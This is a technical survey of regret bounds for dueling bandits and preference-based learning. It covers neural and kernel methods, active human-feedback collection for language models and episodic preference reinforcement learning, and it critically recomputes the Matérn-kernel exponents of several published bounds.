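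Suppose A, B and C have estimated utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and $\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}$ relative to A is 0.4 for B and 0.8 for C. NDB-UCB gives them scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, so it compares A with B. NDB-TS instead randomly draws each option's lead over A. A's lead over itself is always zero, and the drawn lead is positive with probability 23% for B and 13% for C. If the draws are independent, neither is positive in 67% of such rounds, and the learner then compares A with itself and gets no information.

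The regret proof for NDB-UCB is short. Suppose every estimated difference is within $\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}$ of the truth, and write $\omega_t$ for $\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t',x_t)$. Since $x_t'$ has the highest score,

$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le f_{\theta_t}(x_t') - f_{\theta_t}(x_t) + \omega_t \le \omega_t,$$

where the last step holds because $x_t$ has the highest estimate. The second action's shortfall adds $f(x_t) - f(x_t')$, which is at most $f_{\theta_t}(x_t) - f_{\theta_t}(x_t') + \omega_t$. The estimates cancel, so this shortfall is at most $2\omega_t$, and the average regret of the round is at most $1.5\,\omega_t$.

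### The effective dimension

To sum these uncertainties, Verma and colleagues define the effective dimension

$$\tilde d = \log\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\lambda\kappa}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\text{pairs}} v v^\top\Big),$$

where the inner sum runs over every pair available in round $t$, not only the pair shown. It is therefore at least twice the information gain of the actual duels. For both algorithms, regret is of order

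$$\kappa\,\tilde d\,\sqrt{T} + B\sqrt{\kappa\lambda\,\tilde d\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. If $f$ belongs to the RKHS of the tangent kernel, $B$ can be $\sqrt2$ times its norm. Otherwise $B$ may have to grow with $T$, which weakens the bound further.

The bound is sublinear only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, which Verma and colleagues assume. This assumption is reasonable when the same few contexts and actions recur, because $\tilde d$ then grows only logarithmically. It fails when new contexts keep filling the space evenly. For inputs on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) bounds the information gain of the tangent kernel by about $T^{(d-1)/d}$. When inputs are evenly spread, both the information gain and $\tilde d$ grow at this rate. In five dimensions, $\tilde d$ therefore grows as $T^{0.8}$ and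 the regret bound as $T^{1.3}$, which makes the bound vacuous. Even in two dimensions, the regret bound grows linearly in $T$.

Another assumption is that the tangent kernel matrix over all rounds and actions is invertible, so the same context and action must not occur together twice. This conflicts with the favourable case. A search over 275 fixed restaurants violates the assumption in its second round. Listing each distinct vector only once in the matrix would remove the conflict.

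### A width of $T^{14}$

The network's output can differ from its linear approximation by about $m^{-1/6}T^{4/3}$, where $m$ is the network's width. To keep the total error over $T$ rounds constant, the proof needs an error of at most $1/T$ in each round. So $m^{1/6}$ must be at least $T^{7/3}$, which means a width of at least $T^{14}$. For 100 comparisons this is $10^{28}$, before the additional factors for $\kappa$, the depth and the logarithms.

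Verma and colleagues argue that neural networks are preferable because Gaussian processes have limited expressive power. Their theorem can't support this argument because it applies only where the network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel.

The fixed kernel also leaves out feature learning, which is much of what networks do in practice. Suppose utility depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. An ordinary network can turn its first-layer weights towards that direction, so it fits later comparisons with better features. The tangent kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so it treats all directions alike regardless of the results of earlier comparisons.

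### Experiments with synthetic utilities

The experiments use two utility functions, $10(x^\top\theta)^2$ and $\cos(3x^\top\theta)$, with five actions per round and five-dimensional vectors drawn at random. The network has two hidden layers of 50 units. Verma and colleagues retrain it every 20 rounds with 50 gradient steps, fix $\beta_t$ at 1 and repeat each test 20 times. The baselines are CoLSTIM and linear versions of NDB-UCB and NDB-TS, which all use linear utilities.

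Both neural algorithms had lower average and weak regret than all three competitors. Their regret rose as the number of actions or dimensions increased from 5 to 25. A linear model is a weak baseline here because both utilities take the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so the best linear fit over random pairs has zero slope. The experiments did not include a kernel method, although the kernel $(x^\top x')^2$ would reduce the first task to estimating 15 coefficients.

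The tests also depart from the theorem by computing gradients at the current weights instead of the starting weights, so the features change during training. This may well help, but the proof does not cover it. The theorem also assumes utilities between −1 and 1, which keeps $\kappa$ below 9.6. But if every coordinate of $\theta$ has size 0.5, the quadratic utility ranges from 0 to 62.5 and $\kappa$ is about $10^{27}$.

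### From tangent features to language models

In a follow-up, *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose the context too. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, picks the context that contains the most uncertain pair, then two different actions by the rules above. They state that the final policy's shortfall in the worst context shrinks as $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$.

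The proof of this rate has a gap because it relies on the smallest eigenvalue of $V_T$ growing with $T$. $V_T$ has one row per weight, and each comparison adds information in only one direction. A network wide enough for the theory has far more weights than there are comparisons, so some directions receive no information and the smallest eigenvalue stays at its initial value.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same pair uncertainty to language models. DPO uses the model itself as a utility function, so the model's gradients can serve as features. Lin and colleagues keep these gradients manageable by computing them only for LoRA weights, a small set of added parameters, and randomly projecting them to 8,192 dimensions. They also scale each gradient to length 1, because long responses tend to have small gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones.

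In each iteration the learner generates three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and requests labels for 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs. The tests used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. Lin and colleagues report higher average rewards than with random selection and two earlier active methods, although in one setting the methods ended with similar rewards. One of the earlier methods, by Das and colleagues, did not generate new responses as the model improved, so its lower rewards may not be due entirely to how it selects pairs. A reward model trained on human preferences provided the labels and also scored the results.

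The accompanying theorem bounds the error in estimated reward differences for wide, fully connected networks. It does not bound regret, and its conditions exclude transformers whose features change with each round of training.

### Uncertainty on the last layer

A simpler approach uses a language model's last-layer embedding as the feature vector. With a frozen model and a linear head, this approach uses a linear kernel on the embeddings, and the theory for linear utilities applies if the true utility is linear in the embeddings. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) compared eight selection methods on two datasets and three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two classical experimental-design methods applied to the last layer performed best and were the most stable.

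In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) use both the width and the position of the confidence interval to choose pairs. Their greedy rule chooses the pair with the largest value of the interval's half-width minus the absolute estimated difference. A pair with an estimated difference of 2 and a half-width of 1 scores −1, and the learner already knows its likely winner. A pair with an estimated difference of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.5 scores 0.4, so the rule chooses it over the first pair even though its interval is narrower.

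They analyse an example with $d$ unrelated pairs. One pair has a small true difference $\epsilon$, and the others have a difference of 1. To find every winner, a rule based on width alone needs about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For $d = 32$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 3,200 labels versus 132, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving depends on needing to rank every pair correctly. A learner that only needs a good response can leave near-ties unresolved, because the wrong choice is worse by only $\epsilon$.

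Zhao and Jun froze Gemma 2 and trained a linear head on human labels from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, using batches of 50 queries. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule gave consistently higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection, uncertainty sampling, selective sampling, D-optimal design and the method of Das and colleagues. Their general guarantee covers a different algorithm, which they tested only on synthetic data. The guarantee bounds the number of labels needed to classify every pair, not regret, and its confidence interval requires pairs to be chosen without looking at the labels.

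Larger systems often replace the closed-form uncertainty with an ensemble of small networks on the same embedding, whose disagreement measures uncertainty. Mehta and colleagues used dropout for the same purpose. *ActiveUltraFeedback* puts the ensemble on top of a frozen language model and uses it to select from the responses of 30 models. It computes a pair's interval by adding the separate uncertainties of the two responses. This sum can be large even when the responses are nearly identical, whereas the dueling kernel would assign almost no uncertainty to their difference.

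One of the system's new rules, double reversed Thompson sampling, draws two plausible reward functions and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. This rule and a related one outperformed MaxMinLCB and the other dueling-bandit rules. The system matched or exceeded static data collection methods with as little as one sixth of the annotated data. A language model supplied the labels. The regret of the best-performing rules grows linearly because they deliberately include a poor response in each pair.

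*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reduction in the number of choices needed. The learner trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a reward model together, updating both after every 64 choices, and uses an ensemble to help select which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched an offline method trained on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at one million choices, but this extrapolates well beyond the 200,000 training prompts they used.

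Only part of the tenfold saving comes from using uncertainty. The new learner also keeps generating responses from a model that improves during training, while the offline method collects all its responses from the initial model. In addition, the new learner adds a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevents performance from collapsing late in training. The fairest test of the ensemble is against the online learner without it, which has both advantages but picks two of 16 responses at random.

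None of the regret bounds for kernels or wide networks covers this system. Training changes the embedding, so no fixed kernel describes the reward model, and nothing guarantees that the ensemble's disagreement bounds its error. The choices came from a simulator that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards from a larger model trained on human feedback. The same simulator evaluated the final responses, so the tenfold saving has not yet been confirmed with people.

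## Comparing whole episodes instead of single actions

All the algorithms so far compare two single actions. People often judge the outcome of many actions in a row instead, such as a robot's attempt at a task or a whole conversation. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) extends kernel methods to this case. Its algorithm, PROSTO, learns from one binary answer for each pair of whole sequences.

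The usual model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the learner sees a state, such as the position of a robot, and takes an action. The state and action determine a reward and the probabilities of the next state, which are called transitions. After $H$ steps the episode ends. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state and step, and its value is the expected total reward of an episode that follows it. The learner knows neither the rewards nor the transitions. In each of $T$ rounds it runs two policies from the same starting state, and a person says which of the two episodes was better.

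Write $z_h$ for the state and action at step $h$, and $r(z_h)$ for the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The utility of an episode $E = (z_1, \dots, z_H)$ is the sum

$$f(E) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(z_h),$$

and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with these utilities. Regret adds up the average shortfall in value of the two policies. (Pavlovic and colleagues call this weak regret, but it counts both policies.)

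### What one answer leaves open

Suppose an episode is an evening with two steps, dinner and dessert. A person compares ramen and ice cream with pizza and cake, and prefers the first evening 62% of the time. The total rewards therefore differ by 0.5, but many assignments of reward to the steps fit this:

| Ramen | Ice cream | Pizza | Cake | Difference in total | Best evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
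| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ramen, either dessert |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Either dinner, ice cream |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Pizza, ice cream |

Repeating the comparison cannot distinguish these assignments. Comparing ramen with pizza, each followed by cake, would distinguish them, because ramen would win 62%, 50% or 40% of the time, depending on the assignment. But the learner cannot always arrange this comparison, because transitions are random and the cake shop may be closed after dinner.

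Earlier work on this problem used a numerical score for the whole episode. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, estimated the step rewards from such scores by least squares. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study how many more episodes a learner with a fixed dataset needs when it sees only these scores. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, it needs about $H^4/\epsilon^2$ scored episodes, whereas the lower bound for a learner that sees every reward is $H^3/\epsilon^2$. Their hardest case has deterministic transitions and only two actions per step, so the extra factor of $H$ comes entirely from merging $H$ rewards into one score. Their guarantee for comparisons has the same leading dependence on $H$, apart from constants that depend on the comparison model.

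The loss can be much larger for other reward functions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-step problems with known transitions and nonlinear rewards in $d$ dimensions. About $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough if the learner observes the reward at each step, but the number grows exponentially in $d$ if it observes only the total, because the task becomes as hard as learning a single ReLU unit. Rewards from an RKHS avoid this particular difficulty because both they and their sums are linear in the kernel's feature vectors.

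The sum is also an assumption, so PROSTO's guarantee does not cover a person who rejects a whole evening because of one bad step. Ren and Xie prove that a learner with a fixed dataset may need about $2^H$ episodes if an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds.

### A kernel on episodes

Pavlovic and colleagues assume that both rewards and transitions lie in the RKHS of a known kernel $k$ on state–action pairs. With $\phi(z)$ as the feature vector of a step,

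$$r(z) = \theta^\top \phi(z), \qquad P_h(c' \mid z) = \Psi_h(c')^\top \phi(z),$$

where $c'$ is the next state and $\theta$ and $\Psi_h(c')$ have norm at most 1. The reward function is the same at every step, but the transitions may change. It follows that the value of any policy, as a function of the current state and action, also lies in the RKHS, with norm at most $H$. The dimension $d$ counts state and action coordinates together.

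The norm limit on the transitions is too strict for continuous states. It caps the probability density of the next state at 1, and the only such density on a unit cube is the uniform one. Actions would then have no effect on the next state. A higher limit avoids this but makes the constants in the regret bound larger.

The kernel on episodes follows from the sum of rewards. Since $f(E) = \theta^\top \sum_h \phi(z_h)$, the similarity of $E$ to another episode $F = (w_1, \dots, w_H)$ is

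$$k_{\text{ep}}(E, F) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{H} k(z_i, w_j).$$

Putting $k_{\text{ep}}$ into the formula for the dueling kernel gives a kernel on pairs of episodes. With $H = 1$ it is the ordinary dueling kernel.

Suppose the four dishes are unrelated under $k$, and the person has chosen ramen and ice cream over pizza and cake once. With a penalty of $0.5\,\|r\|_k^2$, logistic regression estimates a reward of 0.26 each for ramen and ice cream, and −0.26 each for pizza and cake. The estimates are equal in size because the answer doesn't show which step mattered. Even repeating this comparison endlessly would only lower the squared uncertainty $\sigma^2$ of ramen's reward from 1 to 0.75.

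### How PROSTO chooses its policies

Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a reward estimate $\hat{r}$ to all past answers by logistic regression, with the kernel on pairs of episodes and a penalty $\tau\|r\|_k^2$.
2. Draw two independent random functions from a Gaussian process, one for each policy.
3. Add each random function $\xi$ to $\hat{r}$, and plan with the result from the last step backwards to the first.
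4. Run the two resulting policies, record the transitions and ask which episode was better.

The plan in step 3 assigns to each state and action the estimate

$$\hat{Q}_h(z) = \hat{r}(z) + \xi(z) + \hat{v}_{h+1}(z) + b_h(z),$$

clipped to a range that shrinks as fewer steps remain. Here $\hat{v}_{h+1}(z)$ is the predicted value of the next state, which the learner obtains by kernel ridge regression on past transitions. The bonus $b_h(z)$ is a multiple of that regression's uncertainty. The policy takes the action with the highest $\hat{Q}_h$.

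The learner uses a bonus for the transitions but random noise for the rewards, because the uncertainty about rewards belongs to a whole pair of episodes and is not a sum of uncertainties about single steps. Computing a bonus for the rewards would require knowing in advance which states the learner will visit. A random function gives each step its own number, and the learner can add these up when it plans.

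The noise must still favour episodes that the learner knows little about. Its covariance is

$$\text{Cov}\big(\xi(z), \xi(z')\big) = \beta_r^2\, \phi(z)^\top W^{-1} \phi(z'), \qquad W = \tau I + \sum_i v_i v_i^\top,$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the summed feature vectors of the two episodes in round $i$, and $\beta_r$ is the confidence width for the rewards. After many comparisons of the two evenings, the noise for each single dish is still large, but it nearly cancels in the difference between those two evenings. The learner therefore keeps exploring only what the answers have not settled.

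In the proof, the error in the estimated rewards is at most one standard deviation of the noise. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation about 16% of the time, so in at least about 16% of rounds the noise offsets the error and the plan is nearly optimistic. The proof bounds the regret of all rounds by relating them to these rounds, which multiplies part of the bound by six or more.

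Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and then planning optimistically can fail for general function classes. A wrong reward model can keep the learner away from the states whose data would correct it. PROSTO also fits the rewards separately, but its noise changes the reward estimate itself.

### Controlling the value functions

Unlike with single actions, the regression for $\hat{v}_{h+1}$ has targets that come from the learner's own plan, which depends on the same past transitions. The confidence interval therefore has to hold for every value function that planning could produce. As in POP-BO's proof, a finite list of functions approximates them all to within $\epsilon$, and the interval widens with the logarithm of the list's length.

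For linear rewards and transitions, this logarithm grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so $\epsilon$ can be very small. For Matérn kernels it grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, and the power is large for rough functions in many dimensions. A fine list then makes the interval too wide to be useful, while a coarse list adds an error of about $\epsilon\sqrt{T}$ to the width.

Pavlovic and colleagues balance these effects by tuning $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ together. A larger $\tau$ keeps the norm of $\hat{r}$ and the size of the noise small but biases the estimate. The penalty $\lambda$ in the transition regression does the same for the bonus. Up to logarithmic factors, the best choices are $\tau$ and $\lambda$ of order $T^{d/(\nu+d)}$ and $\epsilon$ of order $T^{-\nu/(2\nu+2d)}$.

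The noise needs separate treatment because draws from a Gaussian process lie outside the RKHS. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008) show that, with high probability, a draw is still within $\epsilon$ of some function in a moderately large norm ball, so it is enough to cover that ball.

### The regret bound

Before tuning, the regret is at most of order

$$H \beta_{\text{trans}} \sqrt{T \gamma_T} \;+\; T H \epsilon \;+\; \beta_{\text{noise}} \sqrt{T \bar{\gamma}_T}$$

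up to logarithmic factors. The first term comes from learning the transitions, the second from the finite list and the third from learning the rewards. Here $\gamma_T$ is the information gain of $k$ with regularisation $\lambda$, and $\bar{\gamma}_T$ is that of the kernel on pairs of episodes with regularisation $\tau$. The width $\beta_{\text{noise}}$ is of order $\kappa H^{3/2}(\sqrt{\bar{\gamma}_T} + \sqrt{\tau})$. The width $\beta_{\text{trans}}$ also contains $\kappa$, because the planned values include the reward estimate and the noise.

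To bound $\bar{\gamma}_T$, the proof treats each comparison as $2H$ separate observations of single steps, which gives $(TH^2/\tau)^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ up to logarithms. This relies on uniformly bounded eigenfunctions, the property that Janz and colleagues say nobody has verified for Matérn kernels. After tuning, the theorem states

$$R_T \lesssim \kappa \max\Big( H^{2.5}\, T^{\,1 - \frac{\nu^2}{(2\nu+d)(\nu+d)}}, \;\; H^3\, T^{\,1 - \frac{\nu}{2\nu+2d}} \Big).$$

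The first power of $T$ is always larger. Its exponent is below 1 for every $\nu$ and $d$, so regret is sublinear for every Matérn kernel. Pavlovic and colleagues describe this as the first such result for preferences in kernel MDPs. However, the $H^{2.5}$ factor seems too small, because with the published tuning, the transition term in the proof also has a factor of $H^3$ at the first power of $T$.

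For $\nu = 2.5$ and $d = 2$, the exponent is 0.80. If the learner knew the transitions, only the third term would remain, and a smaller $\tau$ would lower the exponent to 0.72. GP-UCB with matched regularisation also has an exponent of 0.72 with numerical feedback. The faster growth in $T$ therefore comes from the unknown transitions, not the binary answers.

The binary answers have a large effect through $\kappa$, which grows roughly as $e^H$ because the utilities of two episodes can differ by as much as $H$. It is 9.5 for two steps and 22,028 for ten. With $\nu = 2.5$ and $d = 3$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the published bound falls below the trivial limit of $HT$ after about $10^{10}$ comparisons for two-step episodes and about $10^{41}$ for ten-step episodes.

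### Why partitioning the domain does not work

Some kernel methods for numerical feedback reach the optimal rate by dividing the domain into small cells and fitting a separate estimate in each, using only the observations made there. A function changes little within a small cell, so the confidence interval can be narrower.

An answer comparing two episodes depends on $2H$ steps, which may lie in many different cells. If dinners are in one cell and desserts in another, the learner cannot assign the answer to either. The learner also cannot keep an episode within chosen cells, because the transitions are random.

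Partitioning is difficult even when the learner sees every reward. The learner can choose the cell of its current action but not the cell of the next state, whose value the regression needs. Maran and colleagues (2024) found this problem in Vakili and Olkhovskaya's 2023 proof of the optimal rate. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether PROSTO's bound can be made optimal, because partitioning is the only known way to reach the optimal rate in kernel MDPs.

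Random transitions are the main obstacle to extending methods for single actions to whole episodes. If the transitions were known and deterministic, each sequence of actions from a fixed starting state would lead to one known episode. The learner could then treat each episode as a single action and eliminate episodes in rounds, as MR-LPF does with actions. With random transitions, the learner can choose policies but not the episodes they produce, so it cannot request the pair of episodes whose comparison is most uncertain.

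### Computation and experiments

PROSTO runs in time polynomial in $T$. The method of Maran and colleagues, which uses a reward at every step, also has sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels, but nobody has shown how to run it in polynomial time. For $\nu \ge 1$, however, PROSTO draws the noise on a grid of about $T^{2d}$ points, which takes about $T^{6d}$ operations. With $d = 3$ and 100 rounds, that is $10^{12}$ points and $10^{36}$ operations, so any practical version needs a much coarser grid.

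Pavlovic and colleagues tested PROSTO on a simulated problem with two-dimensional states and one-dimensional actions. The rewards were standard test functions (Hartmann, Ackley and Branin), and each test had five runs. Average regret per round fell towards zero on Hartmann and Ackley. On logarithmic axes, total regret on Hartmann and Branin stayed below a line whose slope was the theorem's exponent. That line leaves out the bound's constants, so its height means little. The tests did not compare PROSTO with a competing algorithm.

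They also required little planning. States lay in a square with sides of length 1, and the next state followed a normal density with standard deviation 1, centred halfway between the current state and the action. If the density is normalised over the square, changing the action from 0 to 1 moves the average next state by only about 0.04 in each coordinate. A learner that maximised only the immediate reward would probably have done nearly as well.

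### Linear rewards and selected questions

Learning is easier if the reward is linear in $d$ known features and another algorithm does the planning. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) assumes access to a reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a nearly optimal policy for any given reward. The learner draws a reward vector from a normal distribution around the maximum-likelihood estimate and passes it to that algorithm. It then compares an episode from the new policy with one from the previous policy.

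The regret is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3 T}$ up to logarithms, for any transitions. The proof does not need to cover a class of value functions, because the learner never estimates values itself. However, the bound counts only the compared policies, not the practice episodes that the planning algorithm may need. PROSTO learns the transitions from the compared episodes, so its bound includes the episodes used to learn them.

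In a second version, the learner asks fewer questions. It collects pairs of episodes until asking about them would add enough information, then uses D-optimal design to select the most informative pairs. It stops selecting once these pairs provide as much information as asking about every collected pair once. The person can answer each batch in parallel, and there are only about $d \log T$ batches. Since the learner selects pairs after running the episodes, it does not have to predict which states they will visit.

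Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested both versions on balancing a pole on a moving cart, with simulated answers based on the task's built-in reward. Over ten runs, both performed about as well as training on the true reward. The version with selected questions performed best and needed far fewer answers. This saving depends on the task. In the worst case, the number of questions must grow in proportion to $T$ to keep regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

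## What each regret bound says for common kernels

POP-BO, MaxMinLCB, MR-LPF and GINOP solve the same problem, but their regret bounds contain different quantities. In this table, $n$ is the number of actions the learner searches over. All four bounds assume Bradley–Terry answers and leave out logarithmic factors in $T$.

| Algorithm | Assumption on $f$ | Leading term | Role of $\kappa$ | Action set | Work per comparison |
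|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP-BO | norm at most $B$ | $\sqrt{\beta_T\gamma_T T}$ | factor of about $\kappa^{3/2}$ | continuous | $n$ convex programs |
| MaxMinLCB | norm at most $B$ | $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ | factor of $\kappa^2$ | continuous | one logistic fit, $n^2$ pairs |
| MR-LPF | norm at most $B$, known $T$ | $\sqrt{\gamma_T T\log n}$ | early rounds and minimum $T$ | finite | $n^2$ pairs, a few fits in total |
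| GINOP | known class, values in $[-S,S]$ | $\sqrt{TD\log N}$ | second term, $\kappa D^2\log N$ | either | one logistic fit, $n^2$ pairs (kernel case) |

Comparing how the bounds grow with $T$ requires choosing a kernel and working out $\gamma_T$, the covering number $N$ and the eluder dimension $D$. The information gain of the dueling kernel grows only as fast as that of a kernel in $d$ dimensions, even though a pair of actions has $2d$ coordinates. Kayal and colleagues note that the dueling kernel's eigenvalues are exactly twice those of $k$. This requires eigenfunctions with mean zero, which the Matérn and squared exponential kernels do not have. But subtracting the mean shifts the list of eigenvalues by at most one place, so their rate of decay and the growth of $\gamma_T$ stay the same.

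### Exponents for the Matérn kernel

Let $a = d/(2\nu+d)$, so that $\gamma_T$ grows as $T^a$. The exponent $a$ is between 0 and 1 and is larger for rougher functions and higher dimensions. Substituting $T^a$ into the bounds gives the exponents below. The last two columns show the resulting powers of $T$ for $\nu = 2.5$ and $T = 10{,}000$, without constants.

| Algorithm | Bound | Exponent of $T$ | Sublinear if | $d=2$ | $d=10$ |
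|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-LPF | $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$ | $(1+a)/2$ | always | 370 | 2,150 |
| MaxMinLCB | $\gamma_T\sqrt{T}$ | $1/2+a$ | $\nu > d/2$ | 1,390 | 46,400 |
| POP-BO, as later papers give it | $(\gamma_T T)^{3/4}$ | $3(1+a)/4$ | $\nu > d$ | 7,200 | 100,000 |

The conditions on $\nu$ follow from the exponents of $T$. For MaxMinLCB, the exponent $1/2+a$ is below 1 only if $a < 1/2$, which means $\nu > d/2$. For POP-BO, $a$ has to be below $1/3$, which means $\nu > d$. With $\nu = 5/2$, all three exponents are below 1 in two dimensions. In ten dimensions $a$ is $2/3$, and only MR-LPF's exponent is below 1.

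Pásztor and colleagues write that their bound grows sublinearly for Matérn kernels, but they state no condition on $\nu$. The bound is sublinear in up to four dimensions when $\nu = 2.5$ and in up to two when $\nu = 1.5$.

MR-LPF's advantage in high dimensions depends on its confidence interval. The published proof that this interval is valid has a gap, and the repair outlined earlier works for Matérn kernels only if $\nu > d$.

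### Covering numbers and information gain

The expression $(\gamma_T T)^{3/4}$ for POP-BO does not come from Xu and colleagues. Their bound contains $\beta_T$, which is of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, where $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the norm ball to within $1/T$. If $\log N$ grows like $\gamma_T$, then

$$\sqrt{\beta_T\gamma_T T} = \sqrt{\sqrt{T\gamma_T}\;\gamma_T T} = (\gamma_T T)^{3/4}.$$

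Pásztor et al. and Ben Yahmed et al. both state that $\log N$ and $\gamma_T$ grow at the same rate. This is true for the linear kernel, where both grow as $\log T$, and for the squared exponential kernel, where both grow as $\log^{d+1}T$, but it is false for Matérn kernels.

A count of bumps shows this. Fill the unit cube with $h^{-d}$ separate bumps of width $h$, each pointing either up or down. A single bump could have a height of about $h^\nu$ at a fixed norm. When all the bumps are present, their squared norms add up, so each can have a height of only about $h^{\nu+d/2}$. Any two of these functions with a different sign at some bump differ by twice that height. To approximate them all to within $\epsilon = h^{\nu+d/2}$, a list needs about one entry for each combination of signs, or $2^{h^{-d}}$ entries. Hence

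$$\log N \gtrsim h^{-d} = \epsilon^{-2d/(2\nu+d)} = \epsilon^{-2a}.$$

Classical results on Sobolev spaces give an upper bound with the same exponent. At $\epsilon = 1/T$, $\log N$ therefore grows as $T^{2a}$, the square of the information gain. For $d = 2$, $\nu = 2.5$ and $T = 10{,}000$, $T^a$ is 14 and $T^{2a}$ is 193.

The square comes from the different eigenvalue cutoffs in the Mercer expansion. With regularisation $\lambda$, $T$ observations can reveal a component of $f$ only if its eigenvalue $\rho_m$ is above about $\lambda/T$. Matérn eigenvalues fall as $m^{-1/a}$, so there are about $(T/\lambda)^a$ such components. A component's amplitude can be as large as $B\sqrt{\rho_m}$, so an approximation to within $\epsilon$ must include every component with $\rho_m$ above about $\epsilon^2$, or about $\epsilon^{-2a}$ components. At $\epsilon = 1/T$, the cutoff is $1/T^2$ instead of $1/T$,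 which squares the count. The two counts would agree at $\epsilon = 1/\sqrt{T}$.

The bounds for MaxMinLCB and MR-LPF do not use a covering number, so this correction leaves their exponents unchanged.

### POP-BO recomputed

With $\log N = T^{2a}$, POP-BO's $\beta_T$ grows as $T^{1/2+a}$ and its regret bound as $T^{3/4+a}$. This bound is a factor of $T^{1/4}$ larger than MaxMinLCB's. Pásztor and colleagues give the same factor, but the factor of $(T/\gamma_T)^{1/4}$ in Kayal and colleagues' comparison is too small. POP-BO's corrected bound is sublinear only if $\nu > 3d/2$. For $\nu = 2.5$ in two dimensions, its exponent is 1.04, so the bound grows faster than $T$ and gives no useful guarantee.

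The theorem in Xu and colleagues' preprint has a still stricter condition,

$$\nu > \frac{d}{4}\Big(3 + d + \sqrt{d^2+14d+17}\Big),$$

which is 6 in two dimensions and about 73 in ten. Two loose ingredients explain it. For the information gain, the proof uses the older exponent $d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))$, which is 0.55 instead of 0.29 for $d=2$ and $\nu=2.5$. For the covering number it uses $T^{d/\nu}$, which is larger than $T^{2a}$. Since a looser estimate of either quantity makes the bound larger, only smoother functions can keep it below $T$.

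The choice $\epsilon = 1/T$ also makes the bound larger than necessary, because for Matérn kernels it requires an enormous list. A coarser list balances the list's length against the approximation error $\epsilon T$. Setting $\epsilon T$ equal to $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon^{-a}$ gives $\epsilon = T^{-1/(2+2a)}$, which is 0.028 in the two-dimensional example. The regret exponent becomes

$$\frac{1+a}{2} + \frac{1+2a}{4(1+a)}.$$

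The learner would have to set the margin of its confidence set to match, but the rest of the proof still applies. The table shows how the versions compare for $\nu = 2.5$ in two dimensions:

| Version of POP-BO's bound | $\log N$ | Exponent | Sublinear for $d=2$ if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem in the preprint | $T^{d/\nu}$ | 1.22 | $\nu > 6$ |
| With the current rate for $\gamma_T$ | $T^{d/\nu}$ | 1.09 | $\nu > 3.6$ |
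| With the correct covering number too | $T^{2a}$ | 1.04 | $\nu > 3$ |
| As later papers give it | $T^a$ | 0.96 | $\nu > 2$ |
| With the coarser list | $\epsilon^{-2a}$ | 0.95 | $\nu > 1.7$ |

The coarser list gives an exponent smaller than $3(1+a)/4$ by $a^2/(4(1+a))$. The later papers' expression is therefore a valid upper bound for a suitably tuned POP-BO, even though the argument for it is wrong.

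### Kernel quantities in GINOP's theorem

GINOP's bound is $\sqrt{TD\log N} + \kappa D^2\log N$. In their appendix, Ben Yahmed and colleagues replace both $D$ and $\log N$ with $\gamma_T$, which gives

$$\gamma_T\sqrt{T} + \kappa\gamma_T^3.$$

For Matérn kernels, the analysis assumes $\nu > 3d/2$. The second term then grows more slowly than the first, so the regret bound grows as $T^{1/2+a}$. MaxMinLCB's bound has the same exponent, but its leading term also contains $\kappa$.

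Neither replacement is valid for Matérn kernels. The covering number contributes $T^{2a}$, and the eluder dimension is larger than $T^a$ because of its regularisation. The bound on $D$ uses a $\lambda$ proportional to $\epsilon = 1/T^2$, so the count of components above $\lambda/T$ becomes

$$(T/\lambda)^a = T^{3a}.$$

Substituting $D = T^{3a}$ and $\log N = T^{2a}$ turns the theorem's bound into

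$$T^{1/2+5a/2} + \kappa\,T^{8a}.$$

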